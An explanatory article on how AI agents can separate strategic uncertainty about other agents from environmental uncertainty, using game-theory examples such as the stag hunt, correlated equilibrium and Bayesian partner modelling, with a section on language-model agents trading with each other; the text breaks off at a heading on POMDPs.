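# Strategic and Environmental Uncertainty in AI Agents' Decisions

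## What strategic and environmental uncertainty are

An AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can face two kinds of uncertainty when it acts among other agents. Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the other agents will do, including the policies, beliefs and reasoning behind their actions. Environmental uncertainty is uncertainty about facts, chances and payoffs that no other agent chooses. For a program that plans shipping routes, the weather is a source of environmental uncertainty, and the routes that rival firms will pick are a source of strategic uncertainty. The distinction comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties' choices. Economists developed it for people and firms before programs began to bargain with each other.

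### The stag hunt and the lottery

A simple game called the stag hunt shows the difference. Two hunters, Ann and Bob, each choose stag or hare at the same time, without talking. Hare gives a certain payoff of 6. Stag gives 10 if the partner also picks stag and 0 otherwise. If Bob picks stag with probability p, stag gives Ann 10p on average, so it beats hare only when p is above 0.6.

Suppose Ann is instead choosing alone between 6 in cash and a lottery ticket that pays 10 with a probability printed on it, and nothing otherwise. If she cares only about the average payoff, she should take the ticket when the printed probability is above 0.6, the same threshold as in the hunt. What she thinks about the draw doesn't affect its outcome. In the hunt, Ann isn't told p, the probability that Bob goes for the stag, and Bob is making the same calculation about her. He will go for the stag only if he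 thinks the probability that she will is above 0.6, so p depends on what he expects of her, which depends in turn on what he thinks she expects of him.

The hunt is a *game* in the technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of available actions for each player, and a utility function for each player, which scores every outcome by how much that player wants it. An outcome is a combination of everyone's actions, so no player controls it alone.

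A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history it may face. A single hunt has no history, so Bob's policy is just his probability p of picking stag. If the two hunt together every week, "stag the first time, then whatever Ann did last week" is also a policy. Game theorists usually call a policy a "strategy", and call it "mixed" if it randomises. Ann's *belief* about Bob is the probability she gives to each thing he might do, and her *best response* is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If she believes that p is 0.7, stag has an expected payoff of 7 and is her best response. Hare is her best response if she believes that p is 0.5, because the expected payoff of stag is then only 5.

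A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. The stag hunt has three: both players pick stag, both pick hare, or each picks stag with probability 0.6, which leaves the partner indifferent between the two animals and so with no reason to change. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, give the textbook description of equilibrium as "rationality plus correct beliefs". Correct beliefs are the harder requirement, because Ann can list all three equilibria and still not know which of them, if any, Bob has in mind. Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour; something else, such as experience of past play, has to make the beliefs correct. Having only one equilibrium would not remove the uncertainty either. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in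 *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, point out that players who all know the game, know that everyone is rational, and know that everyone knows this, still cannot in general deduce what the others will do.

Experiments with people support this. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data on 970 subjects from eight earlier stag hunt experiments. Their analysis centers on how likely a partner can be to pick hare before stag stops being the best response. In Ann's game, that limit is 0.4. Because the limit is below one half, stag is not "risk-dominant", which means that hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to pick either. In games where stag is not risk-dominant, the share of subjects who picked it in the eighth round ranged from none in some sessions to all in others. Payoffs did matter, since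 more people picked stag in games where the limit was higher. But someone who knew every payoff and nothing about the group could have been wrong about p by almost any amount.

### Strategic and structural uncertainty

Economists' distinction between strategic and "structural" uncertainty goes back to the game theorist Adam Brandenburger, who drew it in 1996, according to Morris and Shin's *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (2002). Structural uncertainty concerns the underlying fundamentals of the situation. Environmental uncertainty is another name for it that suits AI agents better. Morris and Shin define strategic uncertainty broadly, as uncertainty about the actions of others, their beliefs, and their beliefs about beliefs. Andersson and colleagues trace the usage further back, to a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

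Morris and Shin begin with a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers that contains no structural uncertainty. Many investors have each lent a borrower 10 dollars. Those who stay in earn 1 dollar if the borrower remains solvent and lose all 10 if the borrower goes bankrupt, while those who withdraw today neither gain nor lose. A single withdrawal is enough to cause the bankruptcy, and everyone knows these numbers. Everyone staying in would be an equilibrium. Summers expected the investors to withdraw anyway, because someone would fear that someone else would be cautious, or would fear that someone else had that fear. Morris and Shin call this "reverberant doubt", a phrase from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

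They then show that uncertainty about what others will do can remain when uncertainty about the facts has gone. In their model, each of many players can join a project at a cost. The project returns 1 to everyone who joined if a large enough share of the players did, and nothing otherwise. Each player's cost is a common amount plus a small private deviation of at most ε, and each player sees only his own cost. Suppose every player joins if his cost is below the same cutoff. A player whose cost is exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether it is high or low compared with the others', so he considers every share of joiners, from nobody to everybody, equally likely. This is true whatever the size of ε, so as ε shrinks towards zero, uncertainty about costs disappears but this player's uncertainty about the others stays as large as it was.

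The same reasoning applies to Ann and Bob. To hunt the stag, Ann gives up a hare worth 6 for a chance at 10, or 0.6 of the prize. With only one partner, a hunter at the cutoff thinks the partner is as likely to join as not, so the cutoff is 0.5. Because 0.6 is above the cutoff, both take the hare, although each would have been 4 better off if they had hunted the stag together. In the model, if the borrower can survive losing a third of the investors, investors stay only if their cost is below 1/3. People who risk 10 dollars to gain 1 face a cost of 10/11, so they leave, although Summers thought that staying in would be a fairly robust outcome in that case.

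This result describes only the player at the cutoff. Once ε is very small, a player whose cost is well away from the cutoff has little doubt about what anyone will do. The result also depends on the private differences between players. If ε is exactly zero, the hunt has three equilibria again, and the model no longer determines which one the players will reach. Still, the argument shows that strategic uncertainty need not shrink in step with uncertainty about the facts.

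The line between the two kinds is sometimes unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four sources of uncertainty in games, which can overlap. Players may be uncertain about what the others will do, what they are thinking, how the game is set up, and which moves have already been made. Suppose Ann does not know whether Bob likes venison. Bob's payoffs are part of the game's structure and he did not choose his tastes, so an economist would call this structural uncertainty. But Ann's own payoffs don't depend on Bob's tastes, which matter to her only as a clue to what he will do. For her decision, not knowing them is therefore part of her strategic uncertainty. Some theorists go further and hold that other people's acts are just more facts about an uncertain world, so the distinction should make no difference to how anyone decides.

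### Chance and ignorance

Both strategic and environmental uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, a distinction common in statistics and machine learning. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the process is fully known, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more evidence could remove. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates them with an unfamiliar coin. After a thousand flips you would know its bias far better than after five, but the next flip would be just as random.

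It is tempting to match the two pairs up, with the environment as the home of chance and other agents as the home of ignorance. In fact all four combinations occur:

| | Aleatoric: the process is known, the outcome is left to chance | Epistemic: the process itself is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Environmental** | A fair die | A die of unknown bias |
| **Strategic** | An opponent that Ann knows to randomise half and half | An opponent of unknown policy |

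An opponent may have good reason to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choice is predictable will lose. If Ann knows that Bob picks stag exactly half the time, she can treat his choice as a lottery with a known probability of 0.5, and she should take the hare. The entries in the right-hand column also involve some chance, since the roll of a die is random even when its bias is unknown.

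Researchers who train several agents together encounter all four combinations. In an appendix, *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), a method for multi-agent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), traces aleatoric uncertainty to both random dynamics in the environment and randomness in the agents' policies, and epistemic uncertainty to both unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar agents. Other papers divide uncertainty differently. *PlanU* (2025), a planning method for language models, uses "environmental uncertainty" only for the randomness of the environment, which is the top left cell of the table. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, separate "aleatory" uncertainty, which nature produces, from "interaction" uncertainty, which arises when agents respond to one another. They class both as irreducible even with complete information.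 That seems too strong for interaction uncertainty, since Bob may simply have a habit that Ann can learn.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model one uses. A coin toss counts as random until someone measures the coin's position and speed precisely enough to predict how it will land. Similarly, if an opponent is a program that picks stag or hare with a pseudo-random number generator, its choice looks random to Ann, but anyone who has the generator's code and starting value can predict it perfectly.

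More evidence does not always reduce ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple construction. A hidden fair coin determines what an observer would see at one location and has no influence on what happens at another. No amount of data from the second location reveals anything about the coin, but a single observation from the first reveals it completely. The same situation arises easily in games. If Ann has picked stag every week for a year, she knows how Bob treats a loyal partner but not how he would respond to a betrayal, and another year of stag would not help her find out. Picking hare for one week would show her, but it would lower her payoff. It might also change how Bob plays from then on, whereas rolling a die does not change how it lands later.

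### Language-model agents

Most of the AI agents now under discussion are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus software, a "harness" and a "scaffold", that lets it work in a loop. In each round the agent acts, observes the effect and uses that observation to decide what to do next. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, but language-model agents are general-purpose, so the same system can write code and negotiate a contract.

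Such an agent has a policy in the sense defined above. *PlanU* writes it as a probability for each action, given the current state and a prompt that contains the task description. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may act differently in two identical situations. The policy also depends on the prompt, so two agents that run the same model can behave quite differently because their owners gave them different instructions. An outsider who knows which model an opponent runs but has not seen its prompt is still in the bottom right cell of the table.

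*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the uses of LLM agents into assisting people and interacting with each other. Commerce is combining the two, because an assistant that buys things for one person will eventually deal with an assistant that sells things for another. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a classified-ads marketplace for employees of its San Francisco office for one week, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. Anthropic wanted to learn, among other things, whether stronger models would have an advantage. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a new economic layer in which agents deal with each other at a scale and speed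 beyond direct human oversight.

Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, gives the example of a second-hand bicycle whose price the buyer's agent may soon settle with the seller's agent without consulting either human. The buyer's agent does not know whether the frame is cracked or how low the other agent will go. If the seller's agent instantly accepts its first low offer, the frame could be cracked, or the seller's agent could have instructions to sell by Friday.

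## When the two kinds of uncertainty need separate treatment

Ann needs a belief about what Bob will do before she can choose between stag and hare, and game theorists disagree about where that belief should come from. Some hold that she should assign a probability to his choice, as she would to rain, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Others hold that, because Bob reasons and the weather doesn't, she must derive her belief from an analysis of how reasoning players act. Designers of AI agents face a practical version of this disagreement when they decide whether to give an agent a single model of what might happen or to keep its model of the world separate from its models of other agents.

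### One probability for everything

Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) point out in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a 1944 book, defined probability as "frequency in the long run". Bob's choice in a hunt that happens only once has no such frequency, unlike the roll of a die. Aumann (1987) writes in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that, on the traditional view, probabilities apply only to events that no rational decision maker controls, so the theorist has to use an equilibrium for the choices of rational players.

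In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage defined probability differently, as one person's degree of belief. He described a decision in terms of *acts*, which the person chooses, and *states of the world*, which she does not. Anyone whose preferences obey Savage's axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under some probability over the states. Under this Bayesian, or subjective, view, Ann can give a probability to a single choice of Bob's.

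In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) applied the subjective view to games, with each player forming a belief about what the opponent will do and choosing the best response to it. They argued that in a game played only once, a player's other opinions matter only through what they imply about the opponent's behaviour. In their account, the difference between single and repeated play matters more than in conventional game theory, while the difference between zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and all other games matters less. They suggested that economists look to cognitive psychology to find out where people's beliefs come from.

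John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), where he defended solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium as attempts to define rational action among players who expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting these concepts discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He wanted game theory to explain how to choose the probabilities rationally.

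How much this information helps Ann depends on the game. Suppose a hare were worth 11 to Bob, more than the 10 he could get from a stag. Knowing his payoffs and that he is rational would then be enough for Ann to be sure that he will take the hare, and a fifty-fifty belief would be a mistake. In the original hunt, either animal can be his best response, so knowing that he is rational hardly helps her estimate p. Kadane and Larkey can accept both cases, because a subjective belief can take account of Bob's rationality like any other evidence.

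Harsanyi's question about the source of the probabilities is harder to answer. Once Ann believes that p is 0.7, she can choose with one multiplication, so the difficulty is in arriving at 0.7. Bacharach and Hurley in 1991 called the players' initial beliefs "the central unknowns of the theory" (quoted in Larrouy and Lecouteux).

### Aumann's pooled states

Aumann set out to reconcile the two camps. In his model, a state of the world describes everything any player might be unsure about, including what every player does. Ann's own action is therefore part of the state, which seems to leave her no choice. Aumann replies that the model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer, who does not know what Ann will want to do. Bob doesn't know either, and Ann has to allow for his ignorance when she predicts what he will do.

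Aumann then proves that if players share a *common prior* and each maximises expected payoff in every state, their actions form a *correlated equilibrium*. Players share a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the action prescribed for their private signal.

His example is the game of chicken, in which each of two drivers can yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, they crash and get nothing. A referee picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth 4 on average and daring 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield,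 so daring gives 7 and yielding 6. Both therefore obey and average 5 each, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently. Obeying is an equilibrium because each driver treats the other's action as an uncertain fact and maximises expected payoff in the ordinary way.

This result requires a common prior. Aumann shows that without one, two players can enter a zero-sum game each expecting to win 3 on average, though they cannot both do so. Hédoin (2016) argues in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Savage's theory gives no reason for two people to share a prior. Even if a method existed for finding the "rational" prior, Ann could rely on it only if she thought Bob used it too. Aumann's model lets her write down her uncertainty about Bob consistently, but it does not give her the value of p.

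### Mariotti's objection

Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, shows that ordering and dominance, two of the less controversial axioms in Savage's foundation for the Bayesian approach, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. Roughly, ordering means that a person can rank all her options consistently, and dominance means that an option which is better in every state is better overall. Mariotti attributes the incompatibility to a deeper conflict between strategic rationality and Savage's division of the world into states and acts.

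Savage assumed, roughly, that the probability of an event does not depend on the prize offered for it. This is a safe assumption about rain, because Ann's bet on rain does not make it more likely. But the assumption can fail in the stag hunt. Suppose a hare becomes worth 11 to Ann. She will now take the hare whatever Bob does, and if Bob knows this, he will take the hare too. Changing Ann's prizes has then changed the probability of the "state" in which Bob hunts the stag.

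A defender of pooling can answer that this is a new game, so Ann is free to hold new beliefs about it. That is a good answer for someone who already has a belief and wants to act on it, but it is less helpful for justifying the belief, because Savage derived a person's probabilities from her choices among many bets on the same states. *Decisions in games* likewise questions whether Savage's axioms can justify Bayesian game theory, but recommends the simpler versions of the theory to anyone who uses it anyway.

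### Where pooling loses nothing

In one kind of decision the dispute makes no practical difference. Suppose Ann chooses once. Let a be her action, b Bob's action, s the facts of the environment, and u(a, b, s) her payoff. If b and s do not depend on what she does, and her choice is no evidence about them, then the expected payoff of her action is

EU(a) = Σ P(b, s) × u(a, b, s),

where the sum runs over every combination of b and s. P(b, s) is her *joint distribution*, the probability that she gives to each combination. Nothing else about Bob or the world enters the formula. Two agents with the same payoffs and the same joint distribution will therefore rank their actions identically, even if one of them pictures Bob as a calculating rival and the other pictures him as a kind of weather.

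An agent needs the joint probability of b and s, not just a separate probability for each. Suppose a stag hunt succeeds only if Bob comes and the sky is clear, and each of these has a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, the hunt succeeds with probability 0.64, so the stag is worth 6.4 and beats the hare. If Bob comes on exactly the clear days, the stag is worth 8. If his absences all fall on clear days, it is worth only 6, no more than the hare. An agent that models b and s separately and ignores the dependence between them can do worse than one that pools both kinds of uncertainty in a single model.

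### The machine and the partner

Pooling the two kinds of uncertainty becomes a problem when one part of the situation changes and the rest stays the same. Suppose an agent and a partner share a task that succeeds only if a machine works and the partner helps. The agent has seen the task succeed 60% of the time, but has never seen which part failed. The machine might work 60% of the time while the partner always helps, or it might always work while the partner helps 60% of the time, or both could be somewhat unreliable.

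| Explanation of the 60% | Success with a new partner who always helps | Success with a new machine that always works |
|---|---|---|
| The machine works 60% of the time; the partner always helps | 60% | 100% |
| The machine always works; the partner helps 60% of the time | 100% | 60% |
| The machine works and the partner helps about 77% of the time each, independently | about 77% | about 77% |

The explanation doesn't matter for the next attempt with the same partner and machine, but it matters a great deal if the agent can replace one of them, because a more helpful partner could raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points or not at all. The agent can't find out which explanation is right by repeating the same kind of attempt. If the machine works with probability m and the partner independently helps with probability h, the agent can estimate only the product m × h from its successes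 and failures. To separate m from h, it has to observe the machine and the partner individually, or change one of them and see what happens.

This is compatible with Kadane and Larkey, and with Aumann. A Bayesian agent can hold one joint distribution over m and h and update it when the partner changes. The loss comes from storing only the 60%. An agent can use a single probability distribution for everything, as long as the distribution has separate variables for the partner and the machine.

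### When the other agent responds

Another agent may also respond to one's actions. Suppose that Ann and Bob hunt every week and that Bob always does what Ann did the week before. So far Ann has chosen stag or hare at random with equal probability, so Bob has hunted stag about half the time. If Ann treats his choice as a lottery with p = 0.5, she will hunt hare every week from then on and get 6 a week. If she hunted stag every week instead, Bob would join her from the second week on, and she would then get 10 a week. Her estimate of p was accurate, but it described Bob's response to her old policy.

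A Bayesian can handle this by letting the state contain Bob's policy instead of his next action. Ann's choice this week does not change whether Bob's policy is to copy her last move. Hédoin notes that a decision can always be redescribed so that the states are independent of the acts. The subjective view also extends to play over several moves. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) report an earlier argument by DeGroot and Kadane that two Bayesians in a sequential game can reason backwards from the last move, although their best strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium. But an agent that stores policies for Bob and physical facts for the weather has already separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice, even if one probability distribution covers both.

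The remedy becomes harder to apply if Bob can foresee Ann's policy, because his own policy may then depend on hers. Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, gives an extreme example called Angels & Demons. An all-knowing being tosses a coin and shows the result to a person, who must choose an honest or a dishonest life. The being rewards honesty after heads and dishonesty after tails, but only if the person would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Someone who considers each result separately will choose honesty after heads and dishonesty after tails, and never receive a reward. Choosing honesty in both cases earns the reward whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. Because the reward after heads depends on what the person would have done after tails, the person must compare whole policies to choose well. An agent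 can face a milder version of this problem if others can see its code or past behaviour.

The agent also has different ways to influence each source of uncertainty. It can repair the machine in the shared task if the machine is at fault, or offer payment, persuade or complain if the partner is. The agent must also interpret evidence from the two sources differently. The buyer of a second-hand bicycle can have the frame tested for cracks, and the result doesn't depend on what the buyer will do with it. If the buyer asks the seller's agent about cracks instead, that agent can answer with the sale in mind, so the answer is evidence about the frame only to the extent that the buyer understands the seller's motives.

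### Agents that reason alike

The formula for EU(a) also assumes that Ann's choice is no evidence about Bob's. That assumption can fail even if neither player can affect the other's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from Aumann's paper, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting yields more whatever the other player does, by 4 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

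Now suppose both players are copies of the same program, and whichever choice one copy makes, the other makes the same choice with probability q. If a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, its expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and q + 6(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if q is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If the program is deterministic and both copies receive identical inputs, q is 1, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

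Theorists disagree about whether a rational player should count this kind of evidence. Hédoin distinguishes causal dependence, in which one choice affects another, from epistemic dependence, in which one choice is only evidence about another. Aumann counts only the information behind a choice as evidence. In the game of chicken, a driver instructed to yield changes their belief about the other driver, then holds that belief fixed while comparing yielding with daring. On this approach, a copy should defect because its decision doesn't affect the other copy.

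In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) asks why a player whose own choice is still open should treat the others' choices as settled. He argues that players who know each other's strategies will coordinate their choices and may cooperate, while players who have only beliefs about each other can reasonably treat their choices as independent. His disagreement with Aumann is unlikely to matter for two agents that merely share a language model, if different prompts keep q well below 6/7. It cannot be avoided for exact copies, and a designer who treats the other copy as part of the environment has taken Aumann's side, perhaps without noticing. An agent that has to predict its own choices also needs a suitable formal model of belief.

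### Risk and ambiguity

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate the two kinds of uncertainty differently in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022). They start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, as with dice, and *ambiguity*, where they are unknown, and claim that the uncertainties of game theory reduce to these two. Chance, which game theorists call "Nature", is assigned a probability distribution over its moves, so its choices are a matter of risk. Players are assigned preferences but no such distribution, so their choices are a matter of ambiguity. If this were right, an agent could use the source of an uncertainty to decide how cautiously to treat it.

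The distinction disappears on the pooled view, because Ann supplies a subjective probability wherever she lacks a known one. Grau-Moya and colleagues reply with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. People who can win a prize by drawing a ball of a certain colour prefer an urn whose mixture they know to one whose mixture they don't. When the prize moves to the other colour, they still prefer the known urn. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices, since a person who thinks it has too few balls of one colour must think it has plenty of the other. Ellsberg's case shows that people can treat ambiguity differently from risk, but it leaves open whether they should. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour could be either a mistake or a sensible refusal to trust an invented probability.

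The link between ambiguity and other players is weaker than the distinction between ambiguity and risk. The team illustrates ambiguity with a box of marbles whose payoffs are unknown, an example that involves no other player. To detect ambiguity, they train several networks on the same familiar situations and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a new situation is ambiguous, whether the cause is an unfamiliar person or an unfamiliar machine. They also describe how learning turns ambiguity into risk, which can happen with an opponent too if he behaves consistently.

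*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) reverses the pairing, treating the environment as ambiguous and the players as a matter of risk. An attacking general can go through the hills or a valley, and a defending general can guard only one of these routes. A storm would destroy an army attacking through the hills, and neither general has any probability for a storm. Konczer gives each general the belief about the weather that would maximise that general's expected regret, meaning the payoff lost by not making the best choice for the actual weather. The defender therefore gives calm weather a probability of about 71%, and the attacker about 41%. The generals' moves, however, have definite probabilities in the solution. The defender guards the hills about 29% of the time, and the attacker goes through them about 59% of the time. These probabilities come from the equilibrium,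 so a real general would still have to trust that the enemy was following it.

Imprecise beliefs about a game can have several sources at once. Those listed by Nau (2011) in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* include incomplete knowledge of payoffs, multiple equilibria, and differences between the players' priors. An agent should therefore judge separately how well it knows each probability, rather than infer this from whether the probability concerns a person or a process. Worst-case decision rules, which guard against poorly known probabilities, are as relevant to an untested machine as to an unknown opponent. The DeepMind proposal is more plausible as a default for first meetings, when an agent may have long records of the weather but none of the stranger it is meeting.

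### Questions for a designer

- **Will the partner or the environment change while the other stays the same?** If so, the agent needs separate estimates for each, and observations that can tell them apart.
- **Can the other agent observe, remember or predict what this one does?** If so, the agent should model the other's policy and compare whole policies of its own.
- **Can the agent question, pay or persuade the other?** If so, it needs to know which failures these could prevent, and what motives may lie behind an answer.
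- **Do the two agents share a model, instructions or training?** If so, their choices may be correlated, and the designer must decide whether the agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

If every answer is no, the agent can safely use one joint distribution over facts and actions.

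## How to represent beliefs about other agents and about the world

An agent that expects its partner to change or react must store its beliefs about the partner in a form it can update. The simplest design keeps one probability distribution over facts about the world and another over the partner's possible policies. Another design, the interactive POMDP, adds the partner's beliefs to the state of the world. A more recent proposal uses a single model to predict everything, including the agent's own next action. These designs differ in what they can express and how much computation they need.

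### Types

Ann needs a list of possibilities for what Bob might be like before she can assign probabilities to them. Game theorists follow Harsanyi, who in 1967 described ignorance about other players as a chance move at the start of the game. Nature draws a *type* for each player, each player learns only their own type, and then they play. A type contains all the private information that matters to a player's decisions, such as what they want and what they believe about the others.

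Suppose Ann gives probability 0.8 to an ordinary type of Bob, who values a hare at 6, and 0.2 to a type who values it at 11 and therefore always takes it. If she expects the ordinary type to hunt the stag nine times out of ten, the probability p that Bob hunts the stag is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and she should hunt the stag too. If she expects the ordinary type to hunt it seven times out of ten, p is 0.56 and she should take the hare. With types, she can combine a belief about Bob's tastes with a belief about how he acts given those tastes, but she still has to supply both beliefs.

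Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, use types to study small doubts about payoffs. In one of their constructions, each player is almost certainly "sane", with the payoffs that everyone expects, but may be "crazy" and indifferent between all strategies. They find that when players disagree slightly about each other's payoffs, the effects can be the same as if they agreed on the payoffs and disagreed about each other's strategies. They conclude that strategic and structural uncertainty are clearly distinct as concepts, but that assumptions about one can't always be separated from assumptions about the other. An observer who sees only how people play may therefore be unable to tell which kind of uncertainty affected their choices.

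If there is more than one other player, Ann must also decide whether their types are related. If she treats them as independent, nothing Bob does can change her belief about a third hunter, Carol. That would be a mistake if Bob and Carol were programs built on the same language model. But if Bob and Carol each have ten possible types, Ann needs 100 probabilities to allow for a connection between them, instead of 20.

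### Two beliefs side by side

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning agent that keeps one probability distribution over how the world works and another over how the other players behave. It plays a *stochastic game*, in which the players' joint actions move the game from one state to another. The agent knows the players, the states and the available actions, but not how likely each joint action is to lead to each state or what the rewards are. Besides the two distributions, it stores the current state and as much of the history as it needs to predict the other players' actions.

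Let w be a hypothesis about the world, σ a policy that the partner may be following, and h the history so far. In state s the agent takes action a and sees the partner take action b. It then sees the new state s′ and the reward r. Bayes' rule gives

P(w, σ | new evidence) ∝ P(w, σ) × P(b | h, σ) × P(s′, r | s, a, b, w),

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. If w and σ were independent beforehand, the right-hand side splits into two factors:

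[P(σ) × P(b | h, σ)] × [P(w) × P(s′, r | s, a, b, w)].

Only σ appears in the first bracket and only w in the second, so the two beliefs stay independent after every update. The agent learns about the partner from the partner's action and about the world from the result of both actions. With 1,000 hypotheses of each kind, the agent stores 2,000 probabilities instead of a million.

Separating beliefs about the partner from beliefs about the world depends on the partner having no private knowledge of the world. If the partner has already inspected a machine and refuses to use it, the refusal is evidence about the machine as well as about the partner. A buyer faces the same problem when the seller's agent knows whether a bicycle frame is cracked.

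Chalkiadakis and Boutilier represent each unknown distribution by a set of counts, known as a Dirichlet prior, so that updates take little computation. Ann might start with a count of 1 for stag and 1 for hare. After seeing Bob hunt the stag seven times and take the hare three times, she has counts of 8 and 4, so she puts the probability that he will hunt the stag next time at 8/12, or about 0.67. Predicting a player's actions from the frequencies of their past actions is called *fictitious play*. The agent counts transitions between states in the same way.

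The agent chooses an action by considering the immediate reward, what it could learn about the game and its partner, and how the partner might respond later. One test game had two risky ways to coordinate, each worth 10 on average to both players, and a safe way worth 2. If the players tried different risky options, each player lost 20. Three rival methods, designed to steer players towards the best equilibria, reached one in almost all of their 30 runs but lost a lot of reward before doing so. When future rewards counted for nearly as much as present ones, two versions of the Bayesian agent earned more in total than these methods, although one version chose the safe option in 16 of its 30 runs. When future rewards counted for less, the other version did worse than a simpler learner that does not observe its partner's actions.

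The exact calculation is generally infeasible, so the agent approximates it. One version does this by sampling five possible games at a time. In games with several states, that version took roughly 8 to 24 times as long to choose an action as the simpler learner, though still only a fraction of a millisecond. It also modelled its partner crudely, using fictitious play, which assumes that the partner draws actions from a fixed distribution. The partner in these tests was another copy of the learning agent, so its behaviour changed as it learned. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier left open the problem of developing realistic partner models that still take little computation to update.

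### When the partner's actions are hidden

If the agent can't see b, it has to consider every action the partner might have taken. The evidence then enters Bayes' rule as

Σ P(b | h, σ) × P(s′, r | s, a, b, w),

summed over the possible values of b. In general this sum doesn't split into a factor for the world and a factor for the partner, so even beliefs that start out independent become linked.

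Suppose a task is either easy or hard, and a partner is either diligent or lazy. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each possibility, treats the task's difficulty and the partner's diligence as independent, and then sees only that the task failed.

| Task and partner | Probability before | Chance of failure | Probability after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, diligent | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
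| Easy, lazy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard, diligent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard, lazy | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 0.5, the overall chance of failure. The probability that the partner is lazy has risen from 0.5 to 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. If the agent then learns that the task was hard, this probability falls to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, because the difficulty partly explains the failure. If it learns that the task was easy, the probability rises to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

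An agent that stored only the two totals, 0.70 for lazy and 0.70 for hard, would miss this. It would still predict the next attempt correctly, since both methods give a 34% chance of success. But when it learned whether the task had been hard, its belief that the partner was lazy would stay at 0.70 either way.

The link disappears if the agent can watch the partner work. Suppose a diligent partner makes an effort 90% of the time and a lazy one 10% of the time. With effort, the task succeeds 95% of the time if it is easy and 55% if it is hard; without effort, the figures are 45% and 5%. These numbers match the failure rates in the table. If the agent sees the partner make an effort and the task fails, it should assign a probability of 0.9 to the partner being diligent and 0.9 to the task being hard. If it then learns that the task was hard, its probability that the partner is diligent stays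 at 0.9.

Hidden actions are common outside simple games. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that in robot soccer and in work alongside humans, an agent often has to infer what others did from sensor data or from changes in its surroundings. Their survey lists learning a policy from such partial evidence as an open problem. A designer who can log every agent's actions has good reason to do so, because the agent can then update its beliefs about other agents and about the world separately, which takes less computation and is still exact. Without the log, the agent needs a joint belief or has to accept some error.

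### POMDPs and the tiger game

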